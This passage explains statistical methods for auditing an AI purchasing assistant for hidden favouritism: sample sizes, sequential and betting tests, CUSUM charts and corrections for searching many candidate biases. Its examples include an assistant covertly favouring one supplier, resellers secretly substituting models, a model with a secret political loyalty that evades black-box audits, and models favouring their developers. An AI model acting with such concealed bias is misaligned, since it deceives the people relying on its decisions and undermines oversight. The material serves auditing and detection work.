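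An auditor can check for this problem by measuring how much A's share varies between batches. In batches of 20 independent even-odds decisions, the standard deviation of A's share would be about 11 points. If the observed standard deviation is 19 points, the design effect is about 2.9. The auditor should also allow for differences in the bids, since A may have made better offers in some batches.

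Repeated runs of the same case are an extreme example of correlated decisions. Zhang and Martinez collected 52,500 judgments by running seven models ten times on each item under three sets of instructions. On the half-correct, half-incorrect part of the test, the correlation between runs (ρ) was 0.50 to 0.93, so ten runs gave only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent runs. This effective number of runs cannot exceed 1/ρ, however many runs are added. For one model, going from ten runs to twenty would raise it only from 1.116 to 1.123.

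Coding tasks show a similar pattern. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) reports correlations of 0.59 to 0.95. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) reports design effects of 2.4 to 12.4 with 13 replicates per task. An auditor with a fixed budget should usually add new cases instead of rerunning old ones.

Repeating a question helps more when the decision is close, because the assistant's choices vary more from run to run. In one of Miller's examples, where answers vary a lot, two models answer the same 198 questions. Taking ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest difference the test can reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5. Even an unlimited number of answers would leave it at about 6.6 points, because the test would still have only 198 questions.

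A correlation shared by all the decisions in a record is harder to deal with, because the auditor can't collect more groups. Lee calculates that if every pair of judgments had a correlation of just 0.001, the effective sample size could never exceed 1,000, so a comparison that needs 1,051 independent judgments would be impossible. Lee found almost no such correlation in the Chatbot Arena data, where people rarely repeat a prompt. But an auditor with only one year of purchasing records can't know how A would have done in a year with different fuel prices, however many awards the record contains.

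### When only some decisions are biased

A system might favour A in only a few of its decisions, such as those above a certain value. An auditor who doesn't know which ones are affected has to count them all. Suppose the affected decisions are a fraction ε of the close calls, and A wins all of them and half of the rest. A's overall share is then ε/2 above one half, and the number of decisions needed to detect the bias grows as 1/ε².

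If every biased decision contains a recognisable mark that never appears in unbiased ones, the auditor needs to find only one marked decision. The probability of finding none in n decisions is (1 − ε)ⁿ, where ε is the fraction of decisions that are biased, so 80 percent power takes about 1.6/ε decisions. As ε falls, this number grows much more slowly than the number needed without such a mark.

| Affected fraction of close calls | Decisions needed without a mark | Decisions needed with a certain mark |
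|---|---|---|
| 20% | 155 | 8 |
| 10% | 620 | 16 |
| 5% | 2,500 | 32 |
| 1% | 62,000 | 161 |

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the second kind of calculation to safety tests, where a harmful answer is the mark. If a model gives harmful answers to 1 percent of prompts, 299 independent prompts will produce at least one such answer 95 percent of the time. If the rate is 1 in 1,000, reaching the same 95 percent takes about 3,000 prompts.

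Marks are rarely so reliable. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) studies companies that resell access to AI models and might secretly send some requests to a cheaper one. The test is to ask the service for random numbers or strings, because each model's attempts at randomness have their own patterns. A classifier scores how unusual each answer would be for the advertised model, and an answer that scores beyond a set threshold counts as a sign that a different model produced it.

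Zhang and colleagues prove that when a substitute model answers a fraction ε of requests, the number of requests needed to detect it grows with 1/ε if the substitute often gives answers that the advertised model almost never gives. If the two models' answers are too similar for this, the number grows with 1/ε². In tests on commercial models, detecting substitution in 5, 10, 20 and 40 percent of requests took about 64, 32, 16 and 8 requests, so halving the fraction doubled the number needed.

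Those four numbers measure how well the method ranks altered services above honest ones, without a fixed false alarm rate. In a separate experiment with a fixed rate, the researchers found nearly the same pattern for clearly different models. But they could not reliably detect a small change to the same model's randomness setting, even with 256 requests.

The test that needs fewer requests also requires knowing precisely how often the advertised model produces tells. If an auditor flags a service after a single tell, even a rare false tell will eventually cause a false alarm. Zhang and colleagues calculate that 3,000 reference answers can guarantee a 5 percent false alarm rate for at most 50 requests, and 10,000 answers for at most 166. Their practical test instead compares the rate of tells with a rate measured beforehand, and the number of requests it needs grows with 1/ε². With 80 requests,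 it detected substitution 85 percent of the time when the service substituted another model in 30 percent of requests, but only 11 percent of the time when the service did so in 5 percent. These results exclude about a fifth of the model pairs, which were too hard to tell apart.

A single close decision in favor of A does not reveal bias, because an impartial assistant also chooses A in half of close decisions. The auditor could look for other signs, such as a written reason that cites a fact missing from the file, but an unbiased assistant may make that mistake too. If it does so in 1 percent of decisions, it has an 80 percent chance of making the mistake at least once in 161 decisions. A single instance would therefore be no evidence of a bias that affects 1 percent of decisions.

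Knowing where the bias is helps more. Suppose the assistant always chooses A in the 1 percent of close calls that involve emergency orders. An auditor who suspects this in advance can examine those orders alone, and flagging bias after five choices of A in a row would give a false alarm rate of about 3 percent. About 500 close calls would include five emergency orders, so the auditor would need a record of that size instead of 62,000. An auditor who tries many groups of orders until one looks suspicious needs a much stricter threshold.

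## Testing continuously while the system runs

A company would rather learn about a bias after 100 close calls than after 1,000, so it has good reason to test the record as it grows. But the sample sizes calculated so far assume that the auditor looks at the results once, at the end. Repeating an ordinary test as the record grows raises its false alarm rate.

### Why repeating an ordinary test eventually flags any system

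Suppose an auditor tests an impartial assistant after every 100 close calls and flags it if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96. The first test has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. The chance that at least one test gives a false alarm is 19 percent after ten tests, 37 percent after 100 and 53 percent after 1,000. If the auditor never stops, the chance approaches 100 percent.

This happens because the z-score keeps fluctuating as the record grows. When the record is 100 times as long as it was at the first test, the original decisions make up only 1 percent of it, and the new z-score has a correlation of 0.1 with the old one. The auditor therefore runs a nearly independent 5 percent risk of a false alarm, and runs another each time the record grows by a similar factor.

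St George's Hospital in London suspended heart transplants in September 2000 because of concern about deaths, and newspapers reported that eight of the last ten patients had died. Poloniecki, Sismanidis and colleagues (2004), in *Retrospective cohort study of false alarm rates*, applied seven tests to all 371 transplants since 1986. Each test gave a signal at some point, although one signal was for an improvement. One test checked whether the death rate exceeded 20 percent and had a 5 percent false alarm rate when used once. Repeating it after every operation raised the false alarm rate over the whole series to 28 percent. The researchers add that nobody can calculate the false alarm rate if people decide to test only after seeing poor results.

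An auditor who wants to test for bias repeatedly while the system runs needs a sequential test, which can be checked after every decision without raising the false alarm rate above the stated limit.

### Wald's sequential probability ratio test

The statistician Abraham Wald developed the best-known sequential test in the 1940s. It compares two specific hypotheses, for example that A wins 50 percent of close calls (no bias) and that A wins 60 percent (bias). After each decision, the auditor updates the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the observed decisions are under one hypothesis than under the other.

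If A wins a close call, the ratio is multiplied by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2. If A loses, it is multiplied by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. Using natural logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the auditor starts at zero and keeps a running total:

1. Add 0.182 when A wins a close call, and subtract 0.223 when A loses.
2. If the total reaches 2.77, stop and flag the assistant.
3. If the total falls to −1.56, stop and clear it.
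4. Otherwise, wait for the next close call.

The auditor would flag the assistant after 16 straight wins for A and clear it after 7 straight losses. After 100 close calls, the auditor would flag it if A had won 62 or more, clear it if A had won 51 or fewer, and keep testing if the number was in between.

The two limits come from the error rates the auditor is willing to accept. Lauritzen (2004), in *The Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, gives them as

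flag at log( (1 − β) / α ) and clear at log( β / (1 − α) )

where α is the false alarm rate and β is the probability of missing the bias. With α at 5 percent and β at 20 percent, the auditor flags the assistant when the record is 0.8/0.05 = 16 times as probable under bias as without it.

A ratio of 16 is enough because every record that ends in a flag is at least 16 times as probable with the bias as without it. Those records have a total probability of about 80 percent if the bias is present, so without it their total probability is at most a sixteenth of that, or 5 percent. Coad (2020) sets out this argument in *Topics in the Design of Experiments*. It covers records of every length, so the 5 percent limit holds however often the auditor looks.

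If A wins 60 percent of close calls, the total rises by an average of 0.020 per decision, and the test takes about 95 close calls on average. The fixed test needs 155 for the same error rates. If the assistant is impartial, the sequential test takes about 66 on average. No other test with error rates this low has a smaller average under either hypothesis. However, a particular audit may still need more than 155 close calls.

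A cleared assistant may still have a smaller bias. If A wins 55 percent of close calls, the total has almost no tendency to rise or fall, and the test clears the assistant about 64 percent of the time. The auditor should therefore report only that the test found no bias as large as 10 points.

The record at the moment of stopping also usually overstates the bias, because the auditor flags the assistant when A has just had a good run. In the extreme case of 16 straight wins, A's win rate in that record would be 100 percent. Close calls decided after the flag would give a better estimate.

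### Testing by betting

Wald's test requires the auditor to choose the size of the bias in advance, whereas testing by betting can adjust to it as results come in. The auditor starts with an imaginary stake of $1 and bets part of it, at even odds, on who will win each close call. If the auditor always bets 20 percent of the stake on A, a win multiplies the stake by 1.2 and a loss multiplies it by 0.8. These are the factors in Wald's test, so the stake is also a likelihood ratio. The auditor flags the assistant when the stake reaches $20.

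If the assistant is impartial, these bets are fair, and no betting strategy can make the stake grow on average. An auditor who starts with $1 and stops on reaching $20 therefore finishes with an average of at most $1. Because the auditor never goes into debt, that average is also at least $20 times the chance of ever reaching $20, so the chance is at most 1 in 20, or 5 percent.

This result, called Ville's inequality, limits the probability that the stake ever reaches $20, however long the auditor plays. The auditor can therefore check the stake after every decision, stop early, or extend the audit without raising the false alarm rate above 5 percent.

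With 20 percent bets, the betting test needs about 150 close calls on average to flag a 60 percent win rate for A. Wald's test needs only 95, but it misses this bias one time in five, while the betting test will eventually detect it. However, the betting test can never show that the assistant is unbiased, so the company has to decide when to stop testing.

Statisticians including Glenn Shafer developed the general method, and Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, adapted it to fairness audits. Their auditor compares two groups, such as men and women applying for credit, and sees one decision from each group at a time. Each pair of decisions multiplies the stake by

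1 + λ × (outcome for the first group − outcome for the second)

The auditor sets λ, the size and direction of the bet, before seeing each pair's decisions. A positive λ is a bet that the system favours the first group, and a negative λ is a bet that it favours the second. λ starts at zero, and the method adjusts it after each result, keeping it between −1/2 and 1/2. If the first group keeps doing better, the bets on it grow. The expected number of pairs before a flag is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the gap, as with a fixed test, apart from a logarithmic factor.

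Chugg and colleagues tried this on models trained with credit, census and insurance data. The models treated the groups unequally, with a gap of about 3 percentage points in the credit data and 6 in the insurance data. For comparison, the researchers also ran an ordinary test after each batch of decisions. When they left the threshold unchanged, this test gave far too many false alarms. It sometimes found a real bias sooner than betting did, but only with a false alarm rate above 50 percent. They then corrected the test by halving the permitted false alarm rate with each new batch, which made it slower. At any given false alarm rate, betting was almost always the fastest method.

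The guarantee holds only if each bet is fair given everything that has happened so far. If a warehouse fire at B makes A the obvious choice for the next month, an auditor who keeps betting on A will build up large winnings even if the assistant shows no favouritism. An auditor can handle smaller common causes, such as a price list that applies to 20 orders, by betting once on A's share of the whole batch. That bet is fair as long as the share would average one half without bias, however closely the 20 decisions are related.

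### Sequential audits with limited access

Outside auditors often pay for each query or can make only a fixed number, so stopping early saves money or queries. In *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026) tested how much an auditor gains from seeing more than the final decisions. Their models predicted whether people earned over $50,000 a year, and the audit checked whether the rates of positive predictions for men and women differed by more than 5 percentage points. They used limits of 2.77 and −1.56, as in the purchasing example, and stopped after 4,000 queries if neither limit had been reached.

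The auditor saw the decisions alone, the probabilities behind them, or the raw numbers that the model converts into probabilities. The table shows the average number of queries over 20 runs for one type of model on two datasets.

| Gap between men and women | Decisions only | Probabilities | Raw numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17.2 points (Adult dataset) | 191 | 94 | 77 |
| 9.2 points (California survey) | 2,349 | 2,157 | 708 |

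The test takes longer when the gap is closer to the 5-point tolerance. The Adult gap exceeds the tolerance by about 12 points and the Californian gap by only 4, so the Californian audit took much longer. A quarter of the Californian runs that used only decisions ended without a verdict.

The audits with richer data compare average probabilities or raw numbers rather than decisions, so they test something slightly different. A model could give men slightly higher probabilities without changing any decisions. In a second set of audits, which covered only people who actually earned over $50,000, the extra data brought no consistent saving. One of those audits had a gap of 7.5 points, and 80 percent of its decision-only runs were inconclusive.

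Pitsiorlas and colleagues also compared their method with a fixed test. In that difficult audit, the sequential test gave the right verdict 20 percent of the time and the fixed test 100 percent. The comparison is unfair to the sequential test, because the fixed test used all 3,362 available cases, and those same cases defined the right answer, so the fixed test couldn't have been wrong. But Wald's limits no longer guarantee the sequential test's error rates, because it allows for many possible gaps instead of two exact hypotheses. In one setting it flagged a compliant model in 2 of 20 runs.

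### Harold Shipman's patients

Hospitals and health researchers have more experience with this kind of monitoring than AI auditors do. Their most famous case is that of Harold Shipman, an English family doctor who murdered more than 200 patients before his arrest in 1998. Most victims were older women, and he signed many of the death certificates.

After Shipman's conviction, Richard Baker, a professor who reviewed the case for the government, counted the death certificates Shipman had signed for patients who died at home or at the practice. He compared the count with the number expected from other local doctors' records. By 1998 the excess among patients aged 65 and over was 175 women and 49 men. *Shipman's statistical legacy* (Spiegelhalter and Best, 2004) reports that this almost exactly matched the number of victims in that age group whom a public inquiry confirmed a year later.

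Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues (2003), in *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests*, asked when a sequential test could have raised the alarm. The test looked for a doubling of the death rate. Since the number of deaths varies from year to year, the running total is

0.69 × (observed deaths) − (expected deaths)

where 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2. The expected number depends on the make-up of the doctor's patient list, so a doctor with many elderly patients isn't penalised for having more deaths. For every death expected, the total falls by about 0.31 if the death rate is normal and rises by about 0.39 if it has doubled.

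The limit for an alarm is 4.6 if the false alarm and miss rates are each 1 percent, and 13.8 if they are each one in a million. The total for Shipman's female patients passed even the higher limit in 1985, thirteen years before his arrest and before most of the murders.

That date depends on the baseline, which is the number of deaths expected. Spiegelhalter and colleagues report that the alarm would have come in 1985 or 1997, depending on the data source and the comparison group. Spiegelhalter and Best point out that the 1985 alarm was only theoretical, because nobody at the time had data on death rates among individual doctors' patients.

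In a later feasibility study, researchers at Imperial College London charted death rates for 1,009 doctors from 1993 to 1999. Even after they adjusted for age and allowed for other unmeasured differences between patients, 12 doctors crossed the alarm limit, including Shipman. The other 11 had many patients who died in care homes, which probably explained their high death rates. England and Wales had more than 27,000 family doctors, so the same alarm rate would have meant investigating over 300. Spiegelhalter and Best therefore recommend treating an alarm as a reason to look for an explanation, starting with errors in the data. An auditor who monitors many AI systems, or one system for many possible beneficiaries, should expect similar results.

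### Heart surgery in Massachusetts

The Shipman analysis used yearly totals. *Evaluation of an automated safety surveillance system* (Matheny, Normand and colleagues, 2011) tested a version that adjusts for each patient's risk. The study applied this version to 23,020 coronary bypass operations in Massachusetts between 2002 and 2007 and compared its alarms with the state's official findings.

The program estimated each patient's probability p of dying within 30 days from factors such as age, diabetes and previous surgery. It then tested whether a hospital's odds of death were twice as high as they should be. In logarithms, each patient changes the total by

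log( R / (1 − p + Rp) ) if the patient dies

log( 1 / (1 − p + Rp) ) if the patient survives

where R is the suspected increase in the odds, here 2. If a patient had a 2 percent risk, death adds 0.67 to the total and survival subtracts 0.02. For a patient with a 20 percent risk, death adds only 0.51 and survival subtracts 0.18. An unexpected death therefore counts for more than an expected one.

The researchers allowed a false alarm rate of 5 percent and a miss rate of 10 percent, which puts the alarm limit at 2.89. They reset every hospital's total to zero each year to match the official reports. The program raised six alarms. Five matched the official findings, which identified one hospital in four consecutive years and another in one year. The other was a false alarm in 2002, when the program had little earlier data to estimate risks from.

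The main benefit would be speed. The public didn't learn about the first hospital's poor results until at least two years after the state collected the data. But the evaluation probably overstates how well the program would work in a live system, because it used records that state reviewers had already checked by hand, and a live system would have to use unchecked ones. The data also included only two poorly performing hospitals, which is too few to estimate reliably how often the program would miss one.

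The same formula works for the purchasing assistant if the auditor has a good estimate of how often an impartial buyer would choose A in each case. With R at 1.5 and evenly matched bids, a win for A again adds 0.182 and a loss subtracts 0.223. If an impartial buyer would choose A 70 percent of the time, a win adds only 0.105 and a loss subtracts 0.300. At 99 percent, a win adds just 0.003. The auditor can include every award without first deciding which are close calls, because the clear cases hardly affect the total.

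### Cumulative sum charts for a bias that starts midway

Wald's test assumes that a bias is either present from the start or absent throughout. Suppose instead that the purchasing assistant is impartial for its first 1,000 close calls, then begins to favour A 60 percent of the time. If the auditor ignores the lower limit and keeps adding scores, the impartial decisions will have brought the total down to about −20 when the bias begins. The total will then take more than 1,100 further close calls to reach the upper limit of 2.77, which is more than the company has in its entire archive.

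A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM chart, solves this by never letting the total fall below zero:

new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + latest score)

*Debate*, an article on methods for monitoring surgeons, explains that this allows a chart to detect a deterioration quickly even after a series of good results. A long impartial period leaves the total at or near zero, so it does not delay the detection of a later change.

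However, a CUSUM chart can never show that a system is unbiased, and it will eventually give a false alarm. Auditors therefore report the average time between false alarms rather than a false alarm rate. With an alarm limit of 5, the chart for the purchasing assistant gives a false alarm about once every 8,500 close calls on average, and detects a shift to 60 percent after about 210. Since one award in ten is a close call, that is about one false alarm in 85,000 awards. In the study of heart transplants, the average wait for a false alarm on one such chart was 3,662 operations, which would take more than a century at the hospital's usual pace.

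English hospitals have used these charts since 2007. According to *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system*, Imperial College produces monthly alerts covering 122 diagnoses and procedures for every general acute hospital group in the National Health Service. An early alert was critical in starting the investigation that uncovered severe failings in emergency care at Stafford Hospital.

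### Model updates and changing caseloads

AI systems change more abruptly than surgeons. If the company replaces the model behind its assistant, the old model's decisions are no longer evidence about the new one. If the test continued, bias in the old model could still push the total over the limit after an unbiased model replaced it. Auditors should therefore start a new test whenever the model or its instructions change.

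Each restart brings a new chance of a false alarm. If the company updates the model four times a year and the auditor allows a 5 percent chance each time, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year could reach 19 percent. The auditor can keep the total below 5 percent by allowing 2.5 percent for the first version, 1.25 percent for the second, and so on. In the betting test, the auditor would then flag the first version at $40 and the second at $80. Doubling the target requires only about 34 more close calls on average when A wins 60 percent of them and the auditor bets 20 percent of the stake.

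Providers sometimes update a model without telling their customers, so a company should also run a test that doesn't require knowing when the model changed. Chugg and colleagues simulated this by switching from a fair model to an unfair one after 400 steps. The betting test took longer to flag the system than if the bias had been there from the start, but it still did better than the corrected ordinary test. It can detect bias that begins late because it bets little while the groups do equally well, which preserves most of the stake. An auditor who bet 20 percent of the remaining stake on A in each of 1,000 impartial close calls would have almost nothing left when the bias began.

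Changes in the caseload are harder to handle because they alter what an impartial system would do. If B moves its warehouse farther away, A's deliveries will be faster by comparison, and an impartial assistant will choose A more often. A chart still set for an even split will raise a false alarm. Poloniecki and colleagues suspected such a change when one of their charts showed an early fall in transplant deaths. The hospital might only have been operating on lower-risk patients.

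Matheny and colleagues kept their baseline current by recalculating the risks every month from the previous 11 months of operations. Doing this with the purchasing assistant would be dangerous, because all the recent decisions come from the system being audited. If the assistant slowly began to favour A, each new baseline would include some of that favouritism, and the chart might never signal. Massachusetts officials faced a milder form of this problem, so they also compared each hospital with a baseline that left out its own patients. All five official findings of a high death rate came from that comparison, and none from the one that included every hospital. An auditor could similarly base the assistant's expected choices on a regular sample of cases that human buyers decide without seeing the suppliers' names.

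To test for a bias towards A's name without estimating a baseline, the auditor can rerun each new close call with the names exchanged and the bids in random order, then bet on whether each flip favours A or B. Without a name bias, flips are equally likely to favour A or B, however much prices and delivery times change. At the rates in the earlier paired test, where 52 of 64 flips favoured A, an auditor who bet half the stake on A each time would reach $20 after about 50 close calls on average.

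## Searching for a bias when the aim is unknown

All the tests described so far, such as betting on supplier A or swapping its name for B's, require the auditor to guess beforehand who benefits. The purchasing assistant might instead favour bids that use a certain freight company, or bids that the same AI model helped to write. An auditor with no particular suspicion could test every possibility, but anyone who looks at enough patterns will find a striking one by chance.

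### How a long search produces false alarms

Suppose the auditor lists 1,000 features a bid might have, and in each of the 1,000 close calls exactly one of the two bids has each feature. If the assistant is impartial, the bid with any given feature should win about 500 times. A test with a 5 percent false alarm rate will still flag about 50 of the features. The feature that wins most often will typically win about 551 times, a result with a p-value of about 1 in 1,400 when taken alone. An auditor who reported only that feature would seem to have strong evidence against an impartial assistant.

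Even a search of only ten independent tests at the 5 percent significance level has a 40 percent chance of producing at least one false alarm, as *Study Designs and Statistical Analyses for Biomarker Research* points out. The auditor also has to count informal tests. An auditor who glances at freight companies, sees nothing odd and moves on to warranties has run two tests, even if only the second appears in the audit.

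### Correcting for the number of candidate aims

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted false alarm rate by the number of tests. With 1,000 candidate aims and an overall limit of 5 percent, the limit for each test is 0.005 percent. The chance of at least one false alarm can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, so it stays at or below 5 percent however much the aims overlap. The allowance for 21 counties and two parties in the Essex case was a correction of this kind. Supplier A's 600 wins would easily pass the corrected test, since multiplying their probability of 1 in 7 billion by 1,000 gives 1 in 7 million.

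The correction costs less data than one might expect. Putting the stricter limits into the basic power formula gives the number of close calls needed to detect a 60 percent win rate with 80 percent power:

| Candidate aims | Standard errors needed for a flag | Close calls needed | Compared with one aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.64 | 155 | 1 |
| 10 | 2.58 | 290 | 1.9 times |
| 100 | 3.29 | 430 | 2.8 times |
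| 1,000 | 3.89 | 560 | 3.6 times |
| 1,000,000 | 5.33 | 950 | 6.2 times |

Each tenfold increase in the number of aims requires about 130 more close calls, so the number required grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of aims. It grows this slowly because the tail of the normal curve thins out very quickly, so a slightly higher threshold removes most of the false alarms.

Geneticists, who often test a million or more genetic variants in one study, rely on this. In *The cost of large numbers of hypothesis tests*, Lazzeroni and Ray (2010) calculate that going from one test to ten takes about 70 percent more data, while going from one million to ten million takes only 13 percent more. Their figure for 1,000 tests is 3.1 times the data rather than 3.6, because they use two-sided tests, which start from a stricter threshold. An auditor who is already testing 1,000 aims therefore has little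 reason to leave out another 500.

Rare features are a bigger problem than long lists. The auditor can learn something about a freight company from a close call only if one bid uses that company and the other doesn't. If that happens in 20 percent of close calls, the auditor needs 2,800 close calls to get 560 useful ones.

### Searching one part of the record and confirming on the rest

The auditor can also split the record at random, search one half by any method, pick the most suspicious aim, and test only that aim on the other half. The second half played no part in the choice, so an aim that stood out in the first half only by chance has the usual 5 percent chance of appearing statistically significant in the second. *Optimal Sample Splitting for Observational Studies* (Yin and Small, 2026) traces the approach to a 1975 paper by the statistician David Cox.

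Splitting the data avoids the large correction but leaves less data for each step. With 560 close calls and 1,000 independent candidate aims, a Bonferroni correction on the full data detects a 60 percent win rate 80 percent of the time. If the auditor splits those close calls in half, the true aim ranks first in the search about 54 percent of the time, and the whole procedure succeeds about 52 percent of the time. Testing the top ten aims on the second half, with a correction for ten tests, raises this to about 66 percent. *Analysis of error control in large scale two-stage multiple hypothesis testing* (2017) reaches a similar conclusion for very large numbers of tests. In the case it analyses, even a well-chosen split can't reliably detect a smaller effect than Bonferroni can on the full data.

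If the auditor has only an archive, splitting the data can have more power than a Bonferroni correction. A cautious test of an archive should allow for some unrecorded fact, such as a free warranty, that might explain part of the result. Many candidate aims then have no chance of passing, but the Bonferroni correction still counts them. Searching the first part of the data can eliminate them, which leaves a much smaller correction for the second part. In simulations in *Protocols for Observational Studies* (2024), Bonferroni had more power for randomised trials, while splitting had more power for observational studies with 100 outcomes. A paired test is closer to a randomised trial, because the auditor controls what changes.

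The two parts needn't be equal. *Cross-screening in observational studies that test many hypotheses* (2017) describes a study that used only 10 percent of its data for planning, but that was still about 13,800 pairs. Ten percent of the purchasing assistant's close calls would be only 100. With that few, a feature with a true 60 percent win rate would have an average z of 2, while the highest z among 1,000 harmless features would be about 3.2 by chance.

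Yin and Small choose the split by simulation. They add artificial effects to real data, try many splits, and see which one detects the most of those effects. An auditor could do the same by changing the winners in some past close decisions to create a known bias. The exact choice matters little, since a range of splits usually does almost as well as the best one.

The main advantage of splitting the decisions is that the auditor can read files, follow hunches and ask a language model for ideas without having to count the candidate biases, which nobody could do accurately anyway. The auditor should keep related decisions in the same part, though. If a batch of orders is divided between the parts, a coincidence caused by one price list will appear in both and look like a confirmed bias.

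New decisions make an even better second sample, and they are easy to get from software. The auditor can search the whole archive, name one aim, and then run a paired test on new cases. In the earlier example, about 50 pairs were enough. The paired test also controls for unrecorded facts, which a second half of the same archive can't do.

### Limiting the share of false discoveries

The Bonferroni correction limits the chance of even one false alarm, which is sensible before a public accusation, but an auditor who only wants leads can accept a few mistakes. Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, proposed limiting the expected share of flags that are false. With a 10 percent limit, an auditor who typically gets 80 flags should expect no more than about 8 false ones.

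Their procedure ranks the p-values from smallest to largest. It then finds the last one that satisfies

p-value ≤ (rank / number of tests) × permitted share of false flags

and flags that aim and every aim ranked above it. Here are the five smallest p-values from a search of ten candidate aims, with both limits set at 5 percent. The other five p-values are all above 0.2.

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
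|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.005 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.030 | 0.005 | 0.025 |

Bonferroni flags two aims and the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure flags four. The Benjamini–Hochberg threshold loosens as strong results accumulate, because a few errors make up a smaller share of a longer list. If there is no real bias anywhere, every flag is false, and the procedure limits the chance of any flag to 5 percent. The Pymetrics study used a correction of this type.

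The limit applies to the list as a whole, and flags near the bottom are more likely to be false than those near the top. Several flags may also reflect a single bias. If the assistant favours A, the search will probably flag A's freight company and A's insurer too. The auditor can separate these possible causes by looking at close calls in which they don't coincide, such as those where B used the same freight company.

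### Biases that affect only some combinations

An assistant can look impartial on every feature taken separately and still be biased on a combination. Suppose the 1,000 close calls consist of 250 orders of each kind below:

| A's win rate | Large orders | Small orders | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent orders | 70% | 30% | 50% |
| Routine orders | 30% | 70% | 50% |
| All | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Supplier A can win half of the urgent orders, half of the large ones and half overall, yet still win most of the orders that are both large and urgent. If those are the most profitable, A gains a great deal. To find such a bias, the auditor has to examine combinations of attributes, whose number grows exponentially with the number of attributes. *humancompatible.detect* (Matilla, Němeček and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the attributes in California's consumer privacy law define 5,772,124,799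 possible subgroups, or more than 140 for every resident.

A Bonferroni correction for all of those subgroups would require only about nine times as much data as a single test. Detecting a shift of 10 percentage points from 50% would take about 1,430 decisions, all from the affected subgroup. Most of the subgroups contain nobody, so the main obstacle is their size rather than the number of tests.

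One solution is to look for the subgroup with the largest effect on the totals. The maximum subgroup discrepancy is

MSD = the largest value, over all subgroups S, of |μ(S) − ν(S)|

where μ(S) and ν(S) are the subgroup's shares of two collections, such as winning bids and losing bids. In the example, A's bids on large urgent orders are 17.5 percent of the winning bids and 7.5 percent of the losing ones, so their discrepancy is 10 points. A's bids as a whole have a discrepancy of zero. *Bias Detection via Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy* (2025) shows that the data needed to estimate this measure grows only in proportion to the number of attributes, even though the number of subgroups grows exponentially. The price is that the measure gives little weight to small subgroups. One that makes up 1 percent of all bids can't have a discrepancy above 2 points, however unfairly the assistant treats it.

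The subgroup with the largest apparent bias in such a search will also tend to look worse than it is, because its ranking is partly due to chance. Cherian and Candès (2024), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, calculate margins of error that hold for every subgroup at once. They draw a new sample from the record, with replacement, and recalculate each subgroup's result. They then find the largest deviation from the original results among the subgroups, after scaling for subgroup size. They repeat this many times and set the margins using the deviation that only 5 percent of the samples exceed. The resampling accounts for the fact that overlapping subgroups share many decisions and so deviate together, while the Bonferroni correction allows for the worst case.

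In one demonstration, Cherian and Candès checked a method whose predicted ranges should contain the true value 90 percent of the time. They examined 1,275 overlapping intervals of an input variable. With 95 percent confidence, the ranges contained the true value at least 80.2 percent of the time in every interval of length 1 and at least 83.0 percent in every interval of length 2. An auditor could make a similar statement about a purchasing system, for example that A's win rate is below 60 percent in every type of order examined.

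Cherian and Candès use a looser guarantee for flagging groups than for certifying them as fair, because they consider a false flag less harmful than a false certificate. They examined COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending, with data on 6,781 people in 58 overlapping groups defined by race, sex and age. Their audit flagged groups whose members the tool wrongly labelled high-risk at a rate more than 5 percentage points above average, and limited the expected share of flags that were false to 10 percent.

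### Where candidate aims come from

No correction helps if the true aim isn't on the list. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) tested five questioning and prompting techniques on a model that was secretly loyal to a politician. None of them exposed the loyalty when auditors didn't know who the politician was. When auditors did know, the most successful technique exposed it in no more than 17 percent of attempts.

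A good first step is to list every party that earns money from each award, including freight companies, insurers, lenders and resellers, and add up how much more each one received across all the awards than the baseline would give it. The parties with the largest surpluses become candidate beneficiaries of a bias. Because the auditor chose these candidates using the outcomes, the auditor has to confirm the result on other decisions.

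The auditor can also ask who trained the system or paid for it. Candidates may include the model's developer, the firm that adapted it for purchasing, the suppliers of training data, and companies in which any of these have invested. The developer belongs on every list of candidates because Lehr and colleagues found that models favoured whichever company their instructions associated them with. The auditor can find these names in contracts and ownership records before anyone looks at an award.

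The auditor should give the most plausible biases a larger share of the permitted false alarm rate. Suppose there are 1,000 candidates and the auditor reserves half of a 5 percent false alarm rate for the ten most plausible. Detecting a 60 percent win rate for one of those ten then takes about 330 close calls, compared with 560 if all candidates had equal shares. For the other 990, the number rises only to about 600. The auditor must choose the ten before seeing the results.

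A third source is the bids themselves. The auditor first scores how far each decision departs from the baseline. If an impartial buyer would choose a bid 70 percent of the time, the bid scores 0.3 when it wins and −0.7 when it loses. The auditor then looks for features of the bids that predict these scores. *Position* (2025), a paper on discovering unknown concepts in data, describes a way to do this with text. A program called a sparse autoencoder converts each document into a short list of active features, a statistical model selects the features that best predict the outcome, and a language model writes a description of each selected feature.

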